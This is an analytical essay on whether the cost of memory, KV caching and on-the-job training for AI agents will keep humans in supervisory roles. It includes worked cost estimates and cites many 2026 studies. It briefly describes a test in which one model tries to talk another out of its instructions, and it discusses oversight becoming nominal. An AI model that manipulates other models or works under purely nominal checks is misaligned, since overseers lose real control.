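# Will inference costs keep humans in supervisory roles over capable AI agents?

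## The argument that cost will keep people in charge

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. By 2026, software engineers at a number of companies were running several agents at once, leaving the engineers to choose the tasks and approve the results. Some people expect humans to keep that supervisory role for a long time because an agent that remembered everything relevant, learned on the job and ran around the clock would cost more than a person who does the same.

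In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) describes going from two coding agents at a time in March to as many as a dozen in June. Duthu is an engineer at Mergify, which makes tools for merging code. Each agent gets one task, plans the change, writes and tests it, and submits it for a person to approve. This cleared about thirty items from a backlog in three weeks. When a reviewer's comments arrive days later, Duthu reopens the saved session, because that agent "already knows why I made every call". The economic argument treats the memory of past decisions as the human contribution, but here that memory is already partly stored in a file the agent can reload. The saved sessions were less help in deciding whether the backlog was worth clearing. The team had put those chores off, perhaps for good reason, and Duthu is not certain that all thirty were worth a reviewer's time.

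Larger companies describe a similar shift. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that agents have moved engineers' effort at Amazon's cloud division towards planning and design. OpenAI built the advertising product in ChatGPT with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). People reviewed the agents' proposed changes in batches, and Brian Yang of OpenAI described engineers as managers of agents.

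### Tokens, context windows and learning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model takes chips and electricity, and customers often pay by the token. The cost of running the model is called the inference cost, and it is separate from the cost of training. Long tasks raise the inference cost because each step adds text that the model has to process in later steps.

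A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, put the usual maximum in March 2026 at around a million tokens, and noted that benchmark results are often better below 200,000. *Why Context Windows Won't Save Us* equates a million tokens with roughly one hour of continuous operation, so everything an agent reads and writes in a year would take about ten thousand times as much. Employees don't remember a year word for word either, but anything an agent needs from months earlier has to be stored outside the window.

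An agent's persistent memory is the information it keeps from one session to the next. It can be text notes, stored intermediate results, or changes to the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed after release. Continual learning, in which a deployed agent gets lastingly better through its own experience, is more ambitious. New training can wipe out old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a popular workaround, low-rank adaptation, in which developers freeze the original model and train a small set of extra weights. One such set takes up no more storage than a short phone video.

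### Four kinds of supervisory work

Running a group of agents is similar to running a team, so Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, recommends the habits of a good technical lead. The job has four functions: setting goals, coordinating the work, checking results, and stopping or redirecting work that has gone wrong. Some of these functions need much more history than others.

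Setting goals needs the most context. ezyang's *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* gives the example of a request for a simple calculator program. An agent that added an automated test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking would look absurd, but if the calculator were going out to real users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The right choice depends on facts that aren't in the request. A senior engineer who joins a company to lead a multi-year project starts by reading code, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. The engineer can learn some things, such as what happens when a feature reaches customers, only by waiting for them to happen.

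Coordination, by contrast, depends mostly on the present state of the work. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes being the only link between several agents for a long time, copying bug reports from one conversation to another and trying to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. Starting in late August, Groth handed that job to an orchestrator, an agent that creates the other agents and assigns their work but builds nothing itself. Groth still had to make decisions and supply missing information, and remained the bottleneck. Even an orchestrator may be unnecessary. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents in early 2026 that claimed tasks by writing small text files into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced one of them to pick another.

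Checking work requires background in some cases but not in others. A machine can run a program's tests without knowing the program's history. But a change can pass every test and still undo something a colleague did last year for a good reason, and catching that requires a person who remembers the reason or a file that records it. The same is true of stopping work. Cutting off an agent that has started to delete the wrong files takes alertness and a working off switch, but ending a project that is running well because the customer no longer wants it takes months of background.

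If long memory turns out to be expensive for agents, the expense protects people's role in setting goals and in making the harder judgements when checking and redirecting work. It does very little to protect people whose main job is coordination.

### The five premises

In full, the argument needs five premises, and different evidence would refute each of them.

1. Supervision needs lasting context, of the kind that builds up over months. Long and varied projects that short-lived agents finish from written notes, with hardly any human direction, would count against this.
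2. Giving an agent that context is expensive. The premise fails if notes, stored state or small add-on weights do the job for little money.
3. The agent's whole bill comes to more than a person's pay. The test is the cost ratio: the inference cost of a task done by an agent, divided by the cost of a human doing the same task. For this argument the task has to be supervision, and the bill has to include memory, learning and time spent waiting. A ratio below one refutes the premise, however large the bill looks beside a chatbot subscription.
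4. The agent will go on costing more. A steady fall in the price of equally good work would refute this, unless agents' use of computation grew just as fast.
5. A person whom a firm keeps for this reason exercises oversight. That holds only if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change what the agent does. Someone who lacks any of these and approves the work anyway provides nominal oversight, and evidence that this is the usual case would sink the premise.

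The first four claims support a prediction about payrolls. That prediction is reassuring only if the fifth claim is also true, and the fifth does not follow from the others. A firm that keeps a supervisor because the supervisor is cheap has no obvious reason to pay for the hours it takes to read everything the agents return.

The need for lasting context is already in some doubt, because a project's shared records can hold that context so that no individual agent has to. Carlini's agents worked through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. Each agent started in a fresh environment with no memory of the last session and relied on progress files that earlier agents had left. For just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that could build the Linux operating system's core. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude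 models, later had dozens of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People gave mathematical direction only through occasional remarks about which part to do next. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The work succeeded after the researchers moved it to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents consulted to choose their next step.

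The two projects are strong evidence about the coordination and mechanical checking in a supervisor's job, but weak evidence about setting goals. Both had a fixed goal that could be stated in a sentence, and both had an automatic test of success. Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and other feedback, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Even so, new features kept breaking old ones towards the end. Most companies have no comparable automatic way to check a decision about what to build next.

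The best-known measurements of agents don't settle it either. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, and the evaluation group METR publishes these figures for leading models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the human in the comparison is someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of what an experienced employee does on a familiar project. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so they leave out exactly the kind of knowledge that the first premise is about. (Since May 2026 METR has also warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.)

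*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that memory can save money rather than add to an agent's costs. Once an agent has worked out something important for its job, a company would rather store the answer than pay for the same reasoning every time and risk the agent failing to reach it again. Whether the saving exceeds the cost of storing and rereading the answer depends on how often the agent needs it.

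### Where the parts of the argument come from

No single author seems to have set out all five premises together. The premises come from different writers, who were mostly discussing other subjects.

The economic part comes from the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties gain from dividing work even when one of them is better at everything. A May 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, applied the theory to AI. Computing power is scarce, so using it on one task means giving up another. An AI could use the computing power needed for a radiologist's conversations with patients and colleagues to read thousands of scans instead, so the radiologist keeps the conversations and the judgement that goes with them. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* relies on the same theory but describes lasting, well-paid human work as possible rather than certain.

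Comparative advantage does not by itself show that people will be in charge. In Econlib's illustration, a master weaver is better than the apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins, but the apprentice winds them because the master's time is worth more at the loom. The theory gives the weaker party *some* job, and in this illustration it is the menial one. The conclusion that humans will supervise also requires that supervision be where agents are at the greatest relative disadvantage, and support for that has to come from the first two premises.

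Econlib also gives a reason to expect computation to stay scarce. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but Econlib estimates that transistors can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the width of an atom. This argument is not very convincing, because transistor density did not improve anything like 280-fold in those two years. Most of the fall must have had other causes, and the atomic limit doesn't show how much further those can go. Econlib argues more convincingly that demand grows as prices fall, which could keep computation expensive relative to people. It concedes, however, that if computation does get cheap enough, the floor under human wages falls too.

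Software developers make a more everyday version of the cost argument. They say an agent costs less than a human engineer at first but has to be introduced to the project again every session, while the engineer gets cheaper each month as they accumulate knowledge.

The most direct argument over the first premise took place on an internet forum about AI risk, in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which a single AI system comes to persist over time and build on its own experience. One critic expected companies to keep using large numbers of short-lived, separate instances instead, because faults are hard to reproduce in an agent whose behaviour changes every week, teaching it one task can make it worse at another, and engineers value being able to restart from a known state. A second participant answered that companies could save earlier states, as programmers save earlier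 versions of their code, and that memory may be the reason people fail less as they get used to a task while an AI's failure rate stays the same. This participant thought the dispute depended on whether many tasks require persistent memory, or whether short-lived AIs can do most of the valuable work "with realistic compute". The participant leaned slightly, without much confidence, towards thinking that even a huge context window would not replace human long-term memory.

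Others in the discussion suspected that this was a false choice, because a company could give all its agents a common base of memories and skills, with separate stores for particular teams and projects. One defender of the scenario thought that competition would lead companies to use persistent agents for the most valuable work, above all AI research, despite the engineering objections, and that memoryless copies would remain in use alongside them. Another commenter preferred to reorganize the work around cheap, limited agents, partly because persistent agents bring their own safety problems.

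If short-lived instances with good notes are enough, nobody needs to buy a long-lived agent, so its price is irrelevant to the cost argument. The price is decisive only if the second participant was right.

### Too expensive, or not yet able

Much of what people cite in support of the cost argument concerns AIs' ability rather than their cost. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that most jobs need skills specific to one company and setting, and that AIs have no robust, efficient way to learn them. ezyang considers three ways an agent might get a senior engineer's context (a very long prompt, gathering the information itself, or continual learning) and asks whether they would work, but not what they would cost.

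The two claims overlap. Patel recounts a dinner at which a biologist described judging whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell, and an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. The researcher was probably right, but a job involves many such small judgements, and Patel argues that human workers are valuable because training them isn't laborious. An AI can lack an ability in practice because building it one piece at a time would be too expensive.

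Failure also raises an agent's cost, because failed tasks have to be retried. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's chance of success halves with every extra *h* hours of task length, measured in human working time, that every retry starts from scratch, and that spotting a failure is free. A task of *t* hours then takes 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c* per hour of task length and a person costs *w* per hour, the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*). With attempts at a tenth of the human price, that limit is about 3.3*h*. Halving the price of computation raises it to 4.3*h*, while making the agent more reliable by doubling *h* raises it to 6.6 times the original *h*. Beyond the limit, a person would be cheaper because the agent is unreliable. The cost argument proper is narrower and concerns agents that can do the supervisor's work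 reliably but still cost more than a person.

Both claims predict human supervisors in 2026, but their predictions differ after that. If agents lack the necessary ability, companies can't replace supervisors by spending more, and cheaper tokens may even increase the demand for supervisors, since each can afford to run more agents. A breakthrough in continual learning could then end the need for supervisors quickly and in many firms at once, because every customer can get the same new model. If the obstacle is cost, agents will replace supervisors gradually. Other things being equal, they will first replace the best-paid supervisors and those in jobs where waiting for a human is expensive, and people will stay longest where wages are low and the work isn't urgent. An AI company racing its competitors is therefore one of the least likely places for cost to keep humans in supervisory roles.

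## What it costs an agent to remember

The second premise of the cost argument is that months of context could be expensive for an agent. The expense comes when a model has to turn the text into a form it can work with, hold it in that form, and go through it again each time the agent acts. Storing the text itself is almost free, since a year of notes takes up less disk space than a few photographs.

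### Why context costs money

*What are KV caches really?* (Lockwood, 2026) divides a model's work on a request into two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, which comes first, the model processes all the text in the request, and each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token. Roughly, the key lets later tokens find this one, and the value is the information they take from it. During decode, the model then produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token draws on the keys and values of everything before it. Keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so they never change, and the model can store them in a KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat prefill for every token of the answer.

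Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic. Decode takes little, but the chip has to fetch the cache from memory for every token, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate them. AI companies therefore keep the cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind that sits beside the processor.

Agents add to the cost because they often stop to call tools, such as a search or a test run, and after each call they have to process their whole context again with the result added at the end. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, puts the total at roughly *N* × *T* tokens for a context of *N* tokens and *T* tool calls. If each call also adds *g* tokens to the context, the total is *NT* + *gT*(*T* − 1)/2, and the second term rises with the square of the number of calls. An agent that starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call will have processed about 16 million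 tokens after 100 calls, although the text itself is only 260,000 tokens long.

### How large the cache is

The size of a conventional cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

For each token, every KV head in every layer stores a key and a value, each a list of numbers whose length is the head size. A large model of conventional design might have 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number. Each token then takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens take up 328 GB. The first Harry Potter book, at about 100,000 tokens, takes up roughly half a megabyte as plain text and 33 GB in the cache.

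Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of HBM, so the cache for a million tokens would fill four of them and part of a fifth. All of a model's users can share one copy of its weights, but each user needs a separate cache for any text the others don't have.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has shrunk the cache a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model in which some layers merge the entries of a few neighbouring tokens into one and other layers merge much longer runs. It also stores most of the numbers in one byte instead of two. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of what it would be with 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers, the same settings as in the example above. In the next model, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, layers also share entries with one another, and most numbers take up only four bits. That brings the cache down to 890 bytes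 per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens, about 370 times less than in the example. (The model needs a little more for the most recent tokens, but that part doesn't grow with the length of the context.)

Long contexts also used to need far more arithmetic. In conventional attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so 35 times as much text means about 1,200 times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's newer model quickly scores the compressed entries, and each layer uses only the 512 that look most relevant, plus the latest few tokens. Increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic for each generated token by only a quarter.

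### A year of work in tokens

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has estimated how much context a person's work experience would take up. It assumes that someone reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three academic papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. Epoch rounds this up to 100,000 tokens a day and multiplies by 360 days to get about 35 million tokens a year. That is generous for someone who takes weekends off, since 240 working days at 90,000 tokens come to less than 22 million. But the estimate could also be too low because, as Epoch points out, people can often think faster than they talk.

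At 250 tokens per image and two images a second, a screen recording uses a million tokens in about half an hour. A working year of 2,000 hours would take 3.6 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times the text estimate. Which estimate is closer depends on how much of the job is recorded in words, which is most of it for a manager who works through email, documents and meetings, but not for someone who judges designs by eye.

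The context windows on sale are much smaller than either figure. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek's newer model each take a million tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison of providers, lists the same limit for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. A year of work as text is therefore 35 times too long to fit. Epoch reported that context windows were growing 30-fold a year, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was current at the time, already took a million tokens. Google DeepMind had earlier built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that took ten million tokens and decided not to release it because of the high cost, which is a point in favour of the cost argument.

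### A supervisor's daily bill

Suppose a supervising agent makes 200 calls in an eight-hour day, about one every two and a half minutes, with its whole memory in context each time. Companies charge much less for text already in the cache than for new text. At $0.50 per million cached tokens, re-reading 35 million tokens 200 times costs $3,500 a day. Re-reading a full context window of a million tokens costs $100 a day, and re-reading 100,000 tokens of notes costs $10. A person at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for the same day.

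The $0.50 rate, which was the price for Claude Opus 5, is already out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives a price 60% lower, $0.20 per million tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists the same price for Fable 5.2.

| Memory in context at each call | Tokens re-read in a day | Cost at $0.50 per million | Cost at $0.20 per million | Share of a $1,200 human day, at $0.20 |
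|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens of notes | 20 million | $10 | $4 | 0.3% |
| 1 million tokens, a full window | 200 million | $100 | $40 | 3% |
| 35 million tokens, a year as text (hypothetical) | 7 billion | $3,500 | $1,400 | 117% |

The last row is hypothetical because none of these models accepts 35 million tokens. It also assumes that a company would charge the same price per token for very long contexts as for short ones. That is hard to believe with a conventional cache, because 35 million tokens would take up 11.5 TB for a single agent, more than the memory of 140 H100s. The assumption is more plausible at 890 bytes per token, because the cache would then take up 31 GB and fit on one chip. But DeepSeek designed its model for a million tokens, and even if a longer cache fits in memory, the model may not be able to use what is in it.

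Even this hypothetical agent now costs close to what the person does. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists cached tokens for the earlier Fable 5 at $1 per million, and at that price the agent would have cost $7,000 a day. It would cost the same as the person at about 17 cents per million.

The table includes only the cost of re-reading memory, but running an agent has other costs. Suppose the agent with 100,000 tokens of notes runs on Opus 5.5, and each call adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. Re-reading the notes, which hold the memory of all the earlier days, costs $4. Re-reading the day's new text as it accumulates costs about twice as much, $8. Storing that text in the cache costs $2, and the model's output costs another $2. With the first reading of the notes, the day's total is a little over $16, which is less than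 the cost of seven minutes of the person's time.

### When the cache fails

These low prices depend on the text still being in the cache. Anthropic sells cache storage for five minutes or an hour at a time, and after that the model has to process the text again. At the Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million tokens of new text, 200 readings of a full window would cost $800 instead of $40. If one token in ten misses the cache and has to be cached again at $5 per million, the readings would cost $136.

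Agents read most of their text from the cache. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) uses data from the company's own marketplace, where developers can use many companies' models. Cached text made up just under 90% of the tokens agents used there in September 2026, up from about 60% in January. Over the same period, the median provider's cache rate for agents rose from 44% to 85%, and DeepSeek's reached about 96%. OpenRouter calculates that a typical million agent tokens cost $0.51 on Claude Sonnet 5, compared with $2.08 without caching.

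Coding agents may do slightly better. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark built on agents' coding sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which more than 95% of the text comes from the cache. At this level, small differences in the rate have a large effect on cost. Diogo priced a large set of recorded coding sessions and found that they would cost $1.07 million with perfect caching and $1.97 million at 89%, which is one of the rates reported for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code (another measurement gave 95%). OpenRouter's figures count all new text as a miss, so a supervisor with a long memory should have a higher rate than most agents, because very little of what it reads would be new. Long waits would lower the rate, since a cache can expire while the supervisor is idle.

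The price of cached text may also be well above what it costs the companies. Diogo argues that re-reading it costs them close to nothing. The cache stays in memory during a tool call, and the model has to fetch it for every output token anyway, so the price of output already covers that work. Diogo also points out that Anthropic doesn't count cached text towards the limits on how much input a customer may send. If this is right, prices could fall much further.

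The argument works better for a busy coding agent than for a supervisor. A cache sitting in memory uses no arithmetic or bandwidth, but it takes up space that another customer could use. That hardly matters during a ten-second test, but it matters a lot when a supervising agent waits three hours for other agents to finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists the capacity of HBM and solid-state drives among the main obstacles to cheaper deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that storage is nearly free.

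### Memory chips are scarce

Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents' demand for cache space threatens to worsen an existing shortage of memory chips. Supply is growing too, and Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips has been rising by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Each chip also carries more memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor design as the H100 but 76% more memory, so memory has probably become a larger share of what a chip costs to make.

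That share understates what a long memory can cost. A company that runs out of HBM has to buy whole chips, because it can't buy the memory separately. If one agent's cache fills four H100s, it ties up all four, even if their processors have little to do. The shortage could therefore slow the fall in prices, or even reverse it for a while, which would be a much bigger problem for an agent with a year in its context than for one that works from notes. Scarcity also gives AI companies a strong reason to compress caches or move them somewhere cheaper.

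### Cheaper ways to remember

Prompt caching, the practice behind the low prices above, loses no information. But the model can reuse a cache only up to the first point where the new text differs from the old, because each token's key and value depend on everything before it. An agent that corrects one line near the top of its notes has to pay to have everything below that line processed again. Leaving the mistake in place and adding a correction at the end is cheaper, but doing this for several months would make the notes messy.

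A company can also move a cache to ordinary server memory or a solid-state drive while the agent is idle, but reloading it takes time. At 10 GB a second, the conventional cache for a million tokens loads in about half a minute, and DeepSeek's loads in a tenth of a second. DeepSeek also saves space by discarding the part of the cache that covers recent text and rebuilding it approximately when the agent resumes. In its experiments, the rebuilding reduced performance negligibly, and storing numbers in four bits reduced it marginally.

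The other methods replace the full record with less text. An agent can write a summary when its context window fills up and continue from that. The summary may leave out a detail that later turns out to matter, such as the reason a colleague gave last year for an odd piece of code.

Notes give the agent more control over what to keep, but it has to judge what a fresh copy of the same model would need to know. To do that, it needs a good idea of what it learned on the job and what was already in the weights. Space is less of a problem. If the agent reserves half of a million-token window for notes and adds 1,000 tokens a day, the notes will fit for 500 days. At 10,000 tokens a day, they will fill the space in 50 days, and the agent will have to start cutting.

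With retrieval, the agent keeps everything on disk and searches it for the passages it needs. Loading 20,000 tokens of old documents costs 8 cents on Opus 5.5, or $16 a day if the agent does it at every call. Retrieval fails when the agent doesn't know there is something to look for. An agent about to undo that odd piece of code will search for the reason only if it suspects there was one. DeepSeek's attention method is also a kind of retrieval, since each layer uses only a small selection of the entries, but it searches automatically for every token. Having the record in context therefore has a real advantage, because the agent doesn't have to think of searching.

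A firm could also divide the year's record among thirty-five agents, each of which would read a million tokens and report anything relevant to a question. At $4 per million tokens, each question would cost $140, so an AI supervisor could consult the whole year once or twice a day and still cost much less than the person. This method would miss connections between events in different agents' portions, and, as with retrieval, someone has to ask the question.

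### Whether notes are enough

DeepSeek could measure the loss from its compressed cache by running the same model with and without compression. Nobody can yet measure what an agent loses by relying on a year of notes, because that would require comparing it with an agent that has the full year in its context, and no model on sale can hold that much. The compiler and Fermat projects provide only indirect evidence, because neither separates bad memory from other causes of failure. The Fermat agents succeeded once they had a graph to consult, which suggests that the form of the notes can matter as much as the amount.

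Epoch accepts that there is some truth in the objection that a written summary loses too much of the tacit knowledge people pick up about how to do a task. It suggests that agents could use idle time to review recent experience and draw connections, or that developers could train a cache directly to represent past knowledge more densely than text can. Both would add computing costs not counted above, but would need far fewer than 35 million tokens in context at each call.

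Keeping the full record in context can also hurt an agent's performance. Epoch notes that in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a small vending machine business, models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. In long conversations, models can give so much weight to earlier mistakes that users prefer to start again. Models have improved since then, but in March 2026 Willison noted that they still often do better with shorter contexts. So an agent with good notes might do better than one with everything in context, as well as costing less.

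Considering memory alone, the second premise fails for any supervisory job that an agent can do from notes or from a single full window. Re-reading them costs between $4 and $40 a day, and even at the older prices and with a mediocre cache rate, the cost would stay far below $1,200. Where the agent needs the full text of a year at every step, the premise holds narrowly for now, because the hypothetical price is about a sixth above the person's and no company yet sells the product. It holds by a wide margin for work that only a screen recording can capture, because re-reading 3.6 billion tokens 200 times would cost $144,000 a day. The premise therefore depends on how much of a supervisor's experience can go into notes, which is hardest to tell for setting goals, the job that needs the most context.

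## What it costs an agent to learn on the job

An agent can write a note that a customer dislikes long emails, but it is harder to write down how to tell that a customer is about to leave. People learn that kind of skill from hundreds of small cases, often without putting it into words. The alternative to notes is to change the model's weights so that it behaves differently.

A note takes effect as soon as the agent reads it, and anyone can correct or delete it. But the note doesn't change the model, which has to apply it afresh each time. Training does change the model: a program scores the model's output, or compares it with something better, and adjusts the weights slightly to make good output more likely. After many adjustments, the agent does the job differently with nothing extra in its context window. Weights might capture skills that text doesn't, because a single adjustment can be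 far too slight to be worth a note. But nobody can read a weight change, and one example is rarely enough.

### What training adds to notes

The clearest evidence for training comes from *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), which gave a small model 200 puzzles, each with a hidden rule for turning one grid pattern into another. Hints and wrong answers both used up a fixed budget. A stronger model either wrote notes for the small model or supplied replies that a set of add-on weights was trained to imitate. On 100 new puzzles with unfamiliar rules, the notes did not measurably reduce the budget used, while training reduced it by 29%. Part of that gain came from learning to operate the software around the puzzles. But the trained model solved about 50 of the new puzzles, compared with at most 33 for an untrained model given expert instructions.

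*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite on practical tasks, such as fixing bugs in one code library or correcting queries to one database. Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Training an add-on raised this to 37.0%, putting records of past attempts in the context raised it to 49.4%, and doing both raised it to 51.6%. The 2.2-point gain from adding training to the records is small, given that the last two figures each have a standard error of at least one point.

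The two studies' results probably differ because the agents had different things to learn. An agent that works with the same database every day mostly needs facts about it, and text records facts well. The new puzzles had no rules in common with the old ones, so only a better way of solving puzzles could help. A supervisor needs both kinds of learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that agents with past attempts in their context checked less. On the database tasks, these agents increasingly submitted answers without running a query first, and adding training restored much of the checking. For a supervisor, the restored checking may matter more than the extra two points.

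Training had its largest lead in a test of rule-following. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), one model tried to talk another, the defender, out of its instructions, and changed tactics as the defender improved. The defender kept to its instructions 27.2% of the time with no learning, 24.1% with past examples in its context, and 75.2% with an add-on that the system kept retraining during use. However, all three studies trained models with only eight or nine billion weights. In the puzzle study, the stronger model used its own notes much better than the small one, so training may have less of an advantage in the best models.

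### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network stores old and new skills in the same weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem's discovery to research from 1989. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training or by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills. They can also put the new learning in an add-on, which they can remove if it does harm. Another method, self-distillation, uses the model's previous version as a teacher and trains the new version to stay close to it.

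*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a model that learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. Only a form of self-distillation left all three scores at or above their starting points, though it was poor at replacing outdated facts. A method that stores lessons as text, by repeatedly rewriting the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. An agent that kept its finance notes in a separate file might have avoided that loss.

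Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that continual learning is riskier for a model with broad knowledge, because each update has more to damage, while a model that handles only insurance claims can change freely. Baseten sells services for running many specialized models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper contrasts a model that summarizes thousands of similar documents with an employee, who may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. An instruction like that is the easiest thing to put in a note. The hard part of learning to supervise is acquiring a broad skill from few examples.

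*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two kinds of learning. An agent would store new experience in a memory outside the model and retrieve it when needed. Occasionally, in quiet periods, the system would replay those memories, train the useful ones into the model and prune the rest. The design has not yet been tested as a whole. Infrequent training would keep the cost of updating down, but the cost of running the agent would depend on whether it had its own model or shared one with thousands of others.

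### Why a private copy is expensive

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. With batching, it reads them once and uses them for many users. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) analyses the simplest case, with short contexts and a model that uses all its weights for every token. The time for one pass is then

time per pass = max(*pN*/*R*, 2*bN*/*C*)

where *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *R* the bytes a chip can read per second, *C* the operations it can do per second, and *b* the number of users. The first term is the time it takes to read the weights, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. Each pass gives every user one token, so the chip time per token is the time per pass divided by *b*. Until *b* reaches *pC*/2*R*, each extra user makes tokens cheaper without slowing anyone down. For an H100 and one byte per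 weight, that limit is about 300 users.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB. Sixteen H100s could hold it, with some room for caches, and read it in about 19 milliseconds, so each user would get about 54 tokens a second. If the chips rent for $3 an hour each, a million tokens cost 83 cents when 300 users share the chips and about $250 when one user has them alone. A private copy can therefore multiply the price of output by the number of users who would otherwise have shared the model.

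The penalty is often smaller than that. A firm that runs 30 agents at once on its private copy pays ten times the shared price rather than 300 times. Caches also take up memory, so real batches may be well below 300, which would reduce the penalty further. *Minions* (2025) implies that a long prompt gives the chips plenty of arithmetic to do even for one user, so little of the penalty applies to input. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which speeds up output for a lone user, but a private copy still fills the same sixteen chips.

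The supervising agent with 100,000 tokens of notes cost a little over $16 a day on a shared model. Running its own copy on sixteen chips would cost $384 for eight hours, although it would need only about half an hour to write its 100,000 tokens of output. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, retraining all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it. At $3 per chip-hour, those 160 chips would cost $480 for each hour of training. With one hour of training a night, the agent would cost $864 a day. With two hours it would cost $1,344, more than the person's $1,200, so the cost argument holds for an agent that needs its own chips and that much training.

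### Small add-ons

Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this expense. For each table of weights *W* that it adapts, training produces two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*. The model then uses *W* + *γBA* in place of *W*, where *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. The chips read *W* once for all users, then read each user's *A* and *B*. If each of *b* users has a set of these added tables that is a fraction *f* of the model's size, the chips read 1 + *fb* times as much data as they would for the model alone.

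In the trillion-weight example, an add-on of 1% takes up 10 GB, so the add-ons for 300 users take up 3 TB, three times as much as the model. The factor is then 4, and a million tokens cost about $3.30, far less than $250. With add-ons of 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

Very small add-ons can be enough. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and gets a score. When Thinking Machines Lab tested this on maths problems, the smallest possible add-on matched full retraining, though it had only three million weights for a model with eight billion. A score of right or wrong carries about one bit of information, however long the attempt, so the add-on has little to store. When a model learns by imitating text, a large dataset can exceed the add-on's capacity and make learning less efficient. A year of text from a supervisor is unlikely to do that, because it comes to about 35 million tokens,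 and an add-on 1% the size of a trillion-weight model would have ten billion weights.

The shortage of information is a bigger obstacle. A supervisor who learns only whether each of ten projects a year succeeded gets about ten bits of information. Written criticism contains far more, and the best method in Fallah and colleagues' test used text feedback as well as scores.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives some reason to doubt small updates. Of the eight methods it tested, the most stable changed all the weights, and it suggests that two compact methods learned new skills poorly because they didn't. But it didn't test ordinary low-rank add-ons, so this is weak evidence against them.

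Training an add-on takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. An hour a night on 20 chips would cost $60, and paying four times as much for output would add $6 to the supervising agent's day, bringing the total to about $80. The model would have to reprocess its notes after each update, because the old cache was computed with the old weights, but that costs 40 cents at the Opus 5.5 price.

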